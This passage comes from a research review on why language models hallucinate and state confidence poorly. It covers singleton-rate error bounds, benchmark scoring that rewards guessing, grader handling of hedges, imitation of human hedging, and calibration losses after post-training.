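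The theorem is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and text prediction pushes it toward zero. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training distribution. If a word follows a phrase 70% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76, because its loss is much higher when the word doesn't follow. Similarly, if we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor $s$ and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again, the loss at $s = 1$ changes at a rate whose size is exactly $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training is not complete.

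This is calibration of the probabilities behind the text at only one threshold, which is a weaker condition than a low ECE. It does not ensure that the wording conveys the right level of certainty. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 accurately represents its ignorance of a birthday, but when it writes a sentence, it picks one date and may state it without a hedge.

### Facts that appear once

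Kalai and colleagues get a sharper result for arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the data helps to predict. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and $\delta = 0$, the model must err at least 19% of the time. With a million examples the correction terms are larger and the guarantee drops to about 8%.

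The errors fall on facts that the training data omits, since a model can memorize a fact that appears even once. The share of facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how many are missing. The idea, which comes from Alan Turing, is that if many items in a sample have turned up only once, many more have probably not turned up yet.

Cleaning the data would not remove these errors, because the proof already assumes that every training statement is true. Adding examples of "I don't know" would not remove them either. To show that the bound is nearly tight, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen. For each other question, it abstains at the rate found in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its rate of "I don't know" therefore matches how often writers abstained on that question, whether or not the model has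 the answer. This supports the explanation that models imitate register, because a perfect imitator reproduces the doubts of the people who wrote the text, whose gaps in knowledge differ from its own.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, which can be written only one way, and users ask questions with the same frequencies as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data is noisy or a fact can be phrased in several ways. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound gives no reason to expect errors. If a model confidently names Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, the mistake must have another cause, such as a misconception in the training text. The singleton rate also doesn't easily explain why models so often invent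 books and articles, since people mention publications repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

The bound also covers only models that remain good text predictors. A program that used a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but its $\delta$ would be large. Post-training can depart from text prediction in this way, so the bound alone does not explain why assistants still guess.

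### Guessing on tests

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under such scoring, however low the model's confidence, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

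A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining earns 0, a guess with probability $q$ of being right earns

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive exactly when $q > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint prints 2, which the *Nature* version corrects). The 30% guess now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain.

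| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t = 0$) | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score abstaining below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

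A test designed to discourage guessing can still reward it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that models are meant to skip when unsure. It summarizes results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, and notes that this score rewards any guess with a better than even chance of being right. The formula implies an even lower threshold, because a guess raises the score when its chance of being right exceeds about half the model's current F-score. A model scoring 30% therefore gains from guesses it is only 16% sure of. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions, shows the effect. Claude Opus 4 matched GPT-5 by getting 54% of its attempted questions right, but it attempted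 only 36% of the set and ranked seventh, behind GPT-4o, which attempted nearly all the questions and got 36% of its attempts right.

Tests influence models because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and final versions. Similar scoring can also serve directly as a training reward. OpenAI's developer guide describes graders for reinforcement fine-tuning that return a value from 0 to 1, with optional partial credit. Such a reward can damage calibration as well as encourage guessing. Suppose a model thinks one answer is 60% likely and another 40% likely, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model gives each answer at those rates, it scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average. If it always gives the likelier answer, it scores 0.60. Training on the reward therefore pushes the token probability of that answer toward 1 while its accuracy stays at 60%. This would be consistent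 with GPT-4's loss of calibration in post-training, and it would make repeated sampling a less reliable way to measure the model's uncertainty.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest, so o4-mini scores higher on plain accuracy. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit and invited guesses, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and reached 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. The increase gives a rough check of whether GPT-5-mini had abstained on the right questions. It had been right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but its extra answers, to about 62% of the questions, added only 5.8 percentage points of accuracy, so only about 9% of them were right. GPT-5-mini could not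 have sorted the questions so well without some access to its own likelihood of error.

In a further experiment, four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This cut errors but lowered the accuracy of all four, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the procedure. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the procedure improved scores at every penalty tested. Without the procedure, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, even though the prompt stated the penalty and they could have scored zero by never answering. Incentives therefore can't be the whole explanation. These models either misjudge their chances of being right or fail to act on them.

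### Hedged answers and graders

A model can guess without sounding sure, as in "I think it's Dodoma, but I'm not certain." The scoring argument applies to the wording of a guess only if graders treat that answer differently from "It's Dodoma."

Wei and colleagues tell the SimpleQA grader, a language model, to accept a hedged answer that contains the right information. One of their example answers names Barack Obama's daughters, adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to double-check, and gets full marks. A hedged wrong answer counts as wrong. The grader prompts of *SealQA* (2025) and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also allow hedging. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that has the grader ignore "linguistic cues." Haas and colleagues tightened the rule only for answers that list several candidates, which must settle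 on one to count as an attempt.

With such graders, the best strategy is to answer every question, in any tone. Hedges don't change the score, so this scoring doesn't reward a model for dropping the hedges it learned in pretraining or for putting them in the right places. The default grader in *Model graded*, part of the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute, also marks answers only as correct or incorrect. To reward the wording of an answer or a reported confidence number, a developer has to score the confidence itself, as rewards based on the Brier score do.

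Some graders are less neutral in practice than their instructions. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added epistemic markers to answers that people had already marked right or wrong, then had language models grade them against a reference answer. For answers originally written by GPT-4, these are the shares that two graders accepted as correct:

| Grader | Answers | Plain statement | With a strengthener | With a weakener |
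|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Right | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wrong | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Right | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Wrong | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

The smaller model was a poor grader that accepted plain statements most often, whether they were right or wrong. Training against it would teach an assistant to drop both hedges and expressions of certainty. The larger model showed the same bias much more weakly, and human graders checking correctness showed none. The experiment tested only graders, so we don't know whether this bias has influenced the wording of any deployed assistant, but it would produce the kind of plain wording that models often use. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured the hedges that models used unprompted and found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge but only 2.1% were assertive. The hedges separated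 right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.56.

The same study included questions that left out something essential, such as which person or place the user meant. Binary scoring gives no credit for asking what the user meant, and 52% of the models' answers to these questions were wrong. A model could have stated its assumption before answering without losing points under a grader that ignores extra wording, but only 27 of 471 answers did so. The scoring argument explains why the models guessed, but not why they left out their assumptions.

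### Objections to the incentive argument

Models competing on the same benchmarks abstain at very different rates, so benchmark scores alone don't determine how often models guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on how the research group runs the benchmark, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Developers evidently weigh restraint against accuracy very differently. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong answers carried no penalty, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Since a short instruction can change the rate so much, readiness to guess is partly a response to the prompt, which supports the case for stating the scoring rule. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when penalties are announced may still guess when someone just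 asks a question.

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models won't make the problem disappear, because some questions have no findable answer. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because binary scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails, as it did for many of the chatbots in the Columbia Journalism Review's test. Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

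That reply is correct, but a model that cannot reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones must withhold many right answers to avoid errors, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation. A hedge would let the user keep those answers along with a warning, but the theory scores only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues call this division deliberately simple and say future evaluations should handle phrases such as "I would guess".

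## Confident and hedged wording in training text

If graders ignore hedges, hedging doesn't affect a model's benchmark scores, and habits from its training text can carry over into its answers. People wrote most of that text, and they used words like "perhaps" and "undoubtedly" for their own reasons. The imitation explanation starts with what a model can learn from those words by predicting text.

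### From a writer's doubt to a model's hedge

Suppose a forum thread asks for the capital of Tanzania. Of the people who reply, 70% know the answer and 30% are guessing. Those who know write a plain statement 90% of the time, and the guessers do so 40% of the time. Pretraining pushes the model's probability for each kind of wording toward how often that wording occurs in such threads. For a marker $m$ (or no marker) in a context $x$, the target is

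$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\,P(m \mid x, s),$$

where $s$ is the writer's state of knowledge. Here plain statements make up 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% of the replies, so a perfect predictor writes one 75% of the time. The sum has no term for the model's own knowledge. The figure would be 75% whether the model had read the name of the capital a thousand times or never.

A model that copies human hedging could still hedge slightly more where it is likely to be wrong. Questions that people find hard often concern facts that few texts mention, and models tend to get those facts wrong too. The imitation account therefore predicts a weak link between hedges and errors, like the one *Wrong with Confidence* found for unprompted hedges.

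The mismatch is worse when the writer has information that the model lacks. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an Alignment Forum essay that was online by December 2021, discusses this case. Behaviour cloning means training a system to reproduce what human demonstrators did. For example, a biographer who has seen a birth certificate writes "She was born on 4 May." A model that has never seen the date can imitate the sentence only by guessing a date and stating it as confidently as the biographer did.

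The essay applies the same reasoning to requests for clarification. Someone who already has the background rarely needs to ask, so a model that imitates them rarely asks either and fills the gaps with guesses. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators will copy doubts it doesn't need. The essay expects the problem to persist in far more capable models, because an objective that rewards matching the demonstrator gives no incentive for calibration.

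### Fine-tuning on answers from better-informed people

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the development of ChatGPT, made a similar argument about fine-tuning in an April 2023 talk. The Decoder reported one of his examples, in which a fine-tuning set contains the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the answer "Solo". This teaches the model to state what it knows if it learned that fact in pretraining, but otherwise teaches it to answer without knowing. The people who write the examples usually can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

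Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that when a model is trained on a question whose answer it does not know, it may simply memorize that question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Developers want the model to generalize, though, and the general habit it learns from many such examples is to make up plausible answers.

Learning to copy forum posts in pretraining leaves a model's wording unconnected to its knowledge. Fine-tuning on plainly stated answers can go further and train the model to override whatever sign of ignorance it has. If all 1,000 fine-tuning answers are plain statements and the model knows 600 of them, the other 400 train it to make plain statements when it doesn't know the answer.

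Schulman expected the same problem when developers fine-tune a small model on a larger one's outputs, as Alpaca's makers did. The small model learns to answer like the larger one without having its knowledge. Goldberg adds that the small model may learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the larger model declined them.

Schulman held that models can apparently estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. He argued that example dialogues can teach a model hedging phrases but not when to use them, and he wanted reinforcement learning to teach that.

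One commenter on Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, models fine-tuned on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the base models and the models that then went through reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. A further objection was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights may add the missing fact itself, as pretraining does. That would fix the answer about Han Solo, but it wouldn't stop the model from learning a habit that it applies to other questions. The comparison with base models doesn't refute the argument either, because fine-tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions, which could itself reduce hallucinations. More direct evidence comes from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues,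 2024), which found that a model's hallucinated answers tend to mirror the responses attached to unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

### Counts of markers and percentages

If models imitate, the frequencies of markers in their training text matter. For *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou and colleagues searched The Pile, a large public pretraining collection. In its Stack Exchange section, which contains posts from question-and-answer websites, they counted two phrases of certainty and two of doubt:

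| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

Many confident and hedged phrases in training text had little to do with how likely a claim was to be true. In online posts, people asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", which sounds certain but admits ignorance. People replying often used "I think" to be polite, as in "I think this should work for you". A model that imitates these posts learns social habits along with expressions of doubt.

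The counts also pose a problem for the imitation account. In the answers, the phrases of doubt were four times as common as the phrases of certainty, so a model that answered like a Stack Exchange user would express doubt more often than certainty. The confident tone of chatbots must come from other kinds of text, or from sentences with no marker of doubt or certainty. Such sentences may well be the majority, since even in these answers the four phrases together appeared only about once in 1,850 words, although a full list of markers would turn up more.

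Percentages are also unevenly distributed, with spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. Some of these spikes come from stock phrases, such as "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval", that don't express anyone's confidence. Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" in posts, excluding computer code. In 44 of them the writer negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. A model that learned the phrase from such posts would associate it with doubt at least as much as with certainty.

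"Navigating the Grey Area" tested how 50 phrases affect a model's accuracy by placing each one before the model's answers to trivia questions from four sets. With GPT-3, phrases of doubt gave an average accuracy of 47% and phrases of certainty 40%. On one set, "I'm certain it's" led to 42% accuracy and "I would need to double check but maybe it's" to 56%. "We realize it's" cut accuracy on country capitals to 14%, while many other phrases gave perfect scores on the same questions. Percentages in the prompt did not match accuracy either. After "I'm 90% sure it's", the model was right 57% of the time on one set. Accuracy usually peaked when the prompt gave a figure between 70% and 90%, and fell when it said 100%.

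Phrases about certainty changed GPT-3's answers, even though they have no bearing on facts such as which city is a country's capital. This suggests that the model used the phrases as clues to the kind of text it was continuing. If people often write "I'm sure" when they are stuck, the text that follows is less likely to contain the right answer. Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how predictable the phrases were to the model, so a phrase's rarity alone is unlikely to be the cause. But the researchers chose the marker and the model supplied the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a model picks its own markers. The effect was smaller in better models. On one question set, the gap between the two kinds of phrase was about 8 points for GPT-3 and 3 for GPT-4.

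Ulmer and colleagues extended the counts to four genres: news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and old books. The number 100 was extremely common in news, where it often appeared in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty. The number 50 was much more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Epistemic markers also varied by genre. Ulmer and colleagues argue from these differences that skewed training data causes models to report poorly calibrated confidence scores.

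They then examined 10,000 examples from each of four public fine-tuning datasets. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In every set except Aya, the largest group was neutral or ambiguous markers such as "can". The list of strengtheners is also broad enough to include "will", "must", "fact" and "evidence", so "You will need two eggs" would count as an expression of certainty. The result is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning data leans toward assertive vocabulary than that it leans toward claims of being sure. Neither corpus study measured how many claims have no marker at all, although most chatbot answers have none.

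### Do models reproduce the pattern?

Ulmer and colleagues next tested whether six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, used markers as often as people do. They asked the models 100 questions from each of several subject areas in MMLU and ranked the markers by frequency, once in the responses and once in each text collection. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of marker pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, so about two-thirds to three-quarters of the pairs were in the same order, compared with half by chance. For the percentages that models gave as their confidence, $\tau$ ranged from 0.06 to 0.47.

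A positive $\tau$ is weak evidence of imitation. Ulmer and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the models trained on the texts they tested. Even if the models did, some agreement is inevitable, because "will" and "may" are more common than "incontrovertibly" in almost any English text. Two people who had never read each other's work would also show a positive $\tau$. To demonstrate imitation, researchers would have to change the training text and observe the model's wording change with it.

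To vary the context directly, Ulmer and colleagues asked the six models 250 trivia questions in nine role-play settings, such as an employee answering a boss and a suspect answering an interrogator. In the neutral setting, most models expressed confidence only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When playing a citizen in an audience with a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often with both a hedge and a percentage.

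People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, and the models reproduced that convention. Their knowledge of trivia presumably didn't change when the listener became a monarch, so the setting must have had a large effect on the wording. But the prompts made such an effect more likely, because they invited the models to express confidence in words or numbers or not at all, and the citizen's role description included wanting to make the best possible impression. The experiment shows how much a model's wording can change, but it is weaker evidence of what changes the wording in an ordinary chat.

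The confidence that models report as a number also shifts with the role they play. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o estimate how many of ten science questions they would get right, and separately had them answer the questions. All three gave higher estimates when playing an expert and lower ones when playing a layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama 3 and Claude 3 were also more underconfident when playing a woman than when playing a man. A faithful impression of a layman would include more wrong answers, so the steady accuracy suggests that the models drew their estimates partly from stereotypes about who sounds sure.

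### Tracing a confidence score to known training data

Some developers publish their models' training data, so researchers can check whether a model saw a given text. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, used such models to study which documents had shaped a reported probability. For each test question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the number the model gave. They estimated each document's influence by comparing gradients, which describe the small changes to a model that would make it predict a text better. If the gradients for a document and the test exchange are similar, training on the document probably made the exchange more likely.

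The researchers compared every document from one group with every document from the other and divided the wins of the question-related documents by those of the confidence-related ones. A ratio above 1 means that text about the subject had more influence on the reported number:

| Model | Ratio | Approximate share of comparisons won by question-related text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.78 | 44% |
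| OLMo 2 7B | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% |

General talk about confidence influenced OLMo 2 13B's scores more than text on the topic did, which is consistent with imitation. The two smaller models showed the opposite. Post-training generally didn't change which kind of text had more influence, so pretraining may determine this.

The method is approximate. It examines only 20 documents per question from each body of training data, selected by shared words, and Xia and colleagues note that such influence estimates can predict the effects of retraining poorly. A high ratio also doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a document about Alcatraz could influence the confidence score for a question about Alcatraz without containing any information on how often the model gets such questions right.

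### A uniform tone from varied sources

In ordinary use, a model's wording varies little, though genre can explain the variation that exists. Assistants trained on everything from physics papers to Reddit threads answer most factual questions with plain statements. If they simply matched the genre, they would hedge about as often as people doing the same job, but they don't. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models gave advice to quiz-takers, and the people used hedging words about 40% more often.

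Models can also hedge more than people do. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 150 argumentative essays by people with 75 by models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' essays had twice the density of formulaic hesitancy, meaning phrases that sound uncertain without pointing to any gap in the evidence. The models were hedging on request, since the prompt had told them to engage honestly with uncertainty. Still, the result suggests that asking for uncertainty can produce hesitant wording that doesn't identify anything uncertain.

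Imitation could still explain the uniform tone if chat is its own genre, with a register learned from the fine-tuning examples. A comparatively small set of brisk example answers would then matter more than the many other styles in pretraining text. Much of the cause would lie in post-training, which agrees with a finding Ulmer and colleagues cite that base models favour strengtheners less than assistants do.

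## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Some developers release both the base model and the finished assistant, so researchers can compare them to test how much of the confident tone comes from post-training. Both versions learned from the same pretraining text and have the same size and structure, so if the base model hedges and the assistant doesn't, the change happened in post-training. When a developer also releases a version saved after fine-tuning on example dialogues but before preference training, researchers can narrow down which stage caused the change.

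Comparing a model before and after post-training has two weaknesses. Post-training changes a model's tone, format and accuracy together, so a difference in confidence may be a side effect of another change. The two versions also treat the same prompt differently.

### Hedges before and after preference training

The main evidence on wording comes from Zhou and colleagues, who followed their 2024 test of nine assistants with a test of earlier versions of some of them. They gave the same prompts to three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models: a base model, a version fine-tuned on instructions and a version that also had preference training. They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with the finished chat models. The base models and the instruction-tuned GPT-3 produced more weakeners than strengtheners, and the preference-trained models did the reverse.

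This result counts against the simplest form of the imitation account. Base models imitate pretraining text most directly, and they leaned toward doubt, as the people answering questions on Stack Exchange did. The result also makes it less likely that assistants copy their confidence from brisk example answers, because the instruction-tuned GPT-3 had already learned from examples and still favoured weakeners. The shift toward strengtheners came with preference training, in which raters and reward models give hedged answers lower scores.

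Preference training tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few continuations. Researchers can partly undo this by raising the temperature, which makes the model pick less likely words more often. Zhou and colleagues raised it to the maximum, and the models still produced more strengtheners than weakeners. Concentration is also a poor explanation for the reversal, because if post-training had only sharpened the preferences of a base model that favoured "perhaps" over "I'm sure", the assistant would favour "perhaps" even more.

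The evidence is limited, though. Only the GPT-3 comparison separates instruction tuning from preference training, because the LLaMA-2 comparison goes straight from the base model to the finished assistant. Preference training doesn't always have this effect, since only six of the nine assistants used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners. Nearly all the prompts asked for reasoning or expressions of certainty, so the test doesn't show when plain statements became the default. Zhou and colleagues compared how often the base models hedged, but not whether they hedged on the questions they got wrong, so a base model that hedges more often may be no better at hedging when it is wrong.

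### Token probabilities

In 2023 OpenAI reported that post-training had worsened the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities. Before post-training, the probability that the model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct, but the match was worse afterwards. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found the same general pattern in Llama 2 70B, an openly available model.

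Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked whether the training or the chat format causes the damage. An assistant normally receives text that marks which parts the user wrote and which parts the assistant wrote. The researchers therefore tested each assistant twice on MMLU, once with these marks and once with the bare prompt they gave the base model. They call the finished assistants "instruction-tuned", although these models had been through all of post-training. The expected calibration errors were:

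| Model | Base model | Assistant, bare prompt | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised calibration error by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with the bare prompt, so confidence rose more than the improvement justified. In each family, calibration worsened more in the smaller model than in the larger one. The chat format had the largest effect on Llama 3.1 8B, where it added almost as much error as post-training did, and almost no effect on Qwen3 4B.

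Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a free-form answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

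Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to the pretraining objective, using an argument similar to the one Kalai and colleagues make for a single threshold. If a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, moving some of that probability to other answers would improve its predictions, and pretraining would probably make such a simple adjustment. However, this requires the model to have information, before it starts writing, about how its probability is spread over the possible answers.

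They tested this condition by training a small add-on to predict a model's spread of answers from the question alone. Models whose spread the add-on predicted well were also better calibrated. The condition tends to fail when a model has to work through a mathematics problem to reach its answer, and base models that reasoned step by step were indeed poorly calibrated on mathematics. If the theory is right, a base model has usable information about its own uncertainty from the start of a direct answer, which is hard to reconcile with a strict lack of access to that information. The theory still allows for failures on common misconceptions, where a model can be consistently wrong.

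### Which stage does the damage

The theory covers only training that rewards accurate prediction of text, which includes fine-tuning on example dialogues but not preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this with three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version fine-tuned on dialogues were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimization. This matches the GPT-3 result for wording, although Nakkiran and colleagues measured certainty by agreement among repeated answers.

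*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) offers a more controlled test, since the same model learned from the same data by different methods. It reports an average ECE of 0.034 after further supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 4B and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised training could repair some of the earlier damage to its calibration. But the training data included exercises in judging its own answers, a skill that ordinary example dialogues don't necessarily teach.

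Fine-tuning on dialogues can also worsen calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found higher calibration errors after supervised instruction tuning alone. Label smoothing, a common adjustment that keeps training from pushing the probability of each example token all the way to 100%, reduced the error in every combination of model and dataset with little loss of accuracy. One possible explanation in the paper is that the test questions differ from the fine-tuning examples. This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts calibration only on data like the training data. Preference training and reinforcement learning are still the likelier causes of the largest calibration losses.

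It is less clear what post-training changes inside the model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. The direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same before and after post-training. Base and post-trained models also had largely the same "entropy neurons", which adjust how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. The truth test used simple statements that the researchers supplied, such as which country a city is in, and a model may represent the truth of such statements better than the correctness of its own guesses. Still, the result suggests that post-training can change how confident a model is without erasing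 what it knows.

### Asking a base model how sure it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the versions by asking for confidence. They put each of the four options to the model in turn and obtained a rating for it in three ways. For a measure called P(True), they asked whether the answer was correct and read the token probability of "true". They also asked for a percentage, and for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. P(True) is an internal measure even though it follows a question, while the percentage and the phrase are verbal confidence. The average ECE over the six models was:

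| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Assistant, bare prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Assistant, chat format | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Post-training made all three measures worse, but the base models were already badly calibrated when they had to give a percentage. Their errors averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.52 for Gemma 3 27B. Post-training and the chat format together added an average of about 0.21. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call post-training the root cause of the miscalibration. Their figures support that for token probabilities, but most of the error in reported percentages was there before post-training.

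The test makes the percentages look worse than they would in ordinary use, because three of the four options are always wrong. A model that rates every option at 90% has an ECE of 0.65. The gap between P(True) and the percentage is more informative, because both rate the same options. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.10 on P(True), so it had good information about which options were right. It used that information less well when it had to give a percentage, with an ECE of 0.17 and a Brier score of 0.14, as the separate-generation account predicts. Imitation of the stock percentages in pretraining text could also contribute.

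A model can also have a low calibration error on P(True) without being able to tell right options from wrong ones. A model that rated every option at 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.19, so its ratings were nearly useless for separating right options from wrong ones. The model's later error of 0.65 in the chat format is a large rise in overconfidence, but the base version already had little ability to discriminate.

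### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format lets researchers vary who appears to have given an answer. In one version of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, the user asks a question, an answer such as "Dodoma" appears in the assistant's turn, and the user asks how confident the assistant is in "your answer". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the same answer, and the confidence question refers to "the answer" instead.

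The models were more confident in answers that appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. It ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 for Qwen3 30B's phrases. The effect also appeared on grade-school mathematics, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

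Flattery can't explain this result, because it would raise the model's ratings of the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it. But they placed all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so appearing there was enough on its own to raise confidence in an option. Another possible explanation is that the model imitates conversation, in which speakers usually stand by what they have just said.

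In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found a related bias when they gave five assistants unattributed answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. The reported probabilities barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones written by other models, and they tended to be higher for a model's own wrong answers. The bias may therefore depend partly on the content of the answer as well as on whose turn it appears in.

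Putting the answer in the user's message reduced the average ECE from 0.29 to 0.19 for P(True), from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend it as an easy correction. Much of the improvement could come from the models giving lower ratings, because most of the options are wrong. The average Brier score for phrases fell from 0.43 to 0.18, about the score a model would get by rating every option at 25%.

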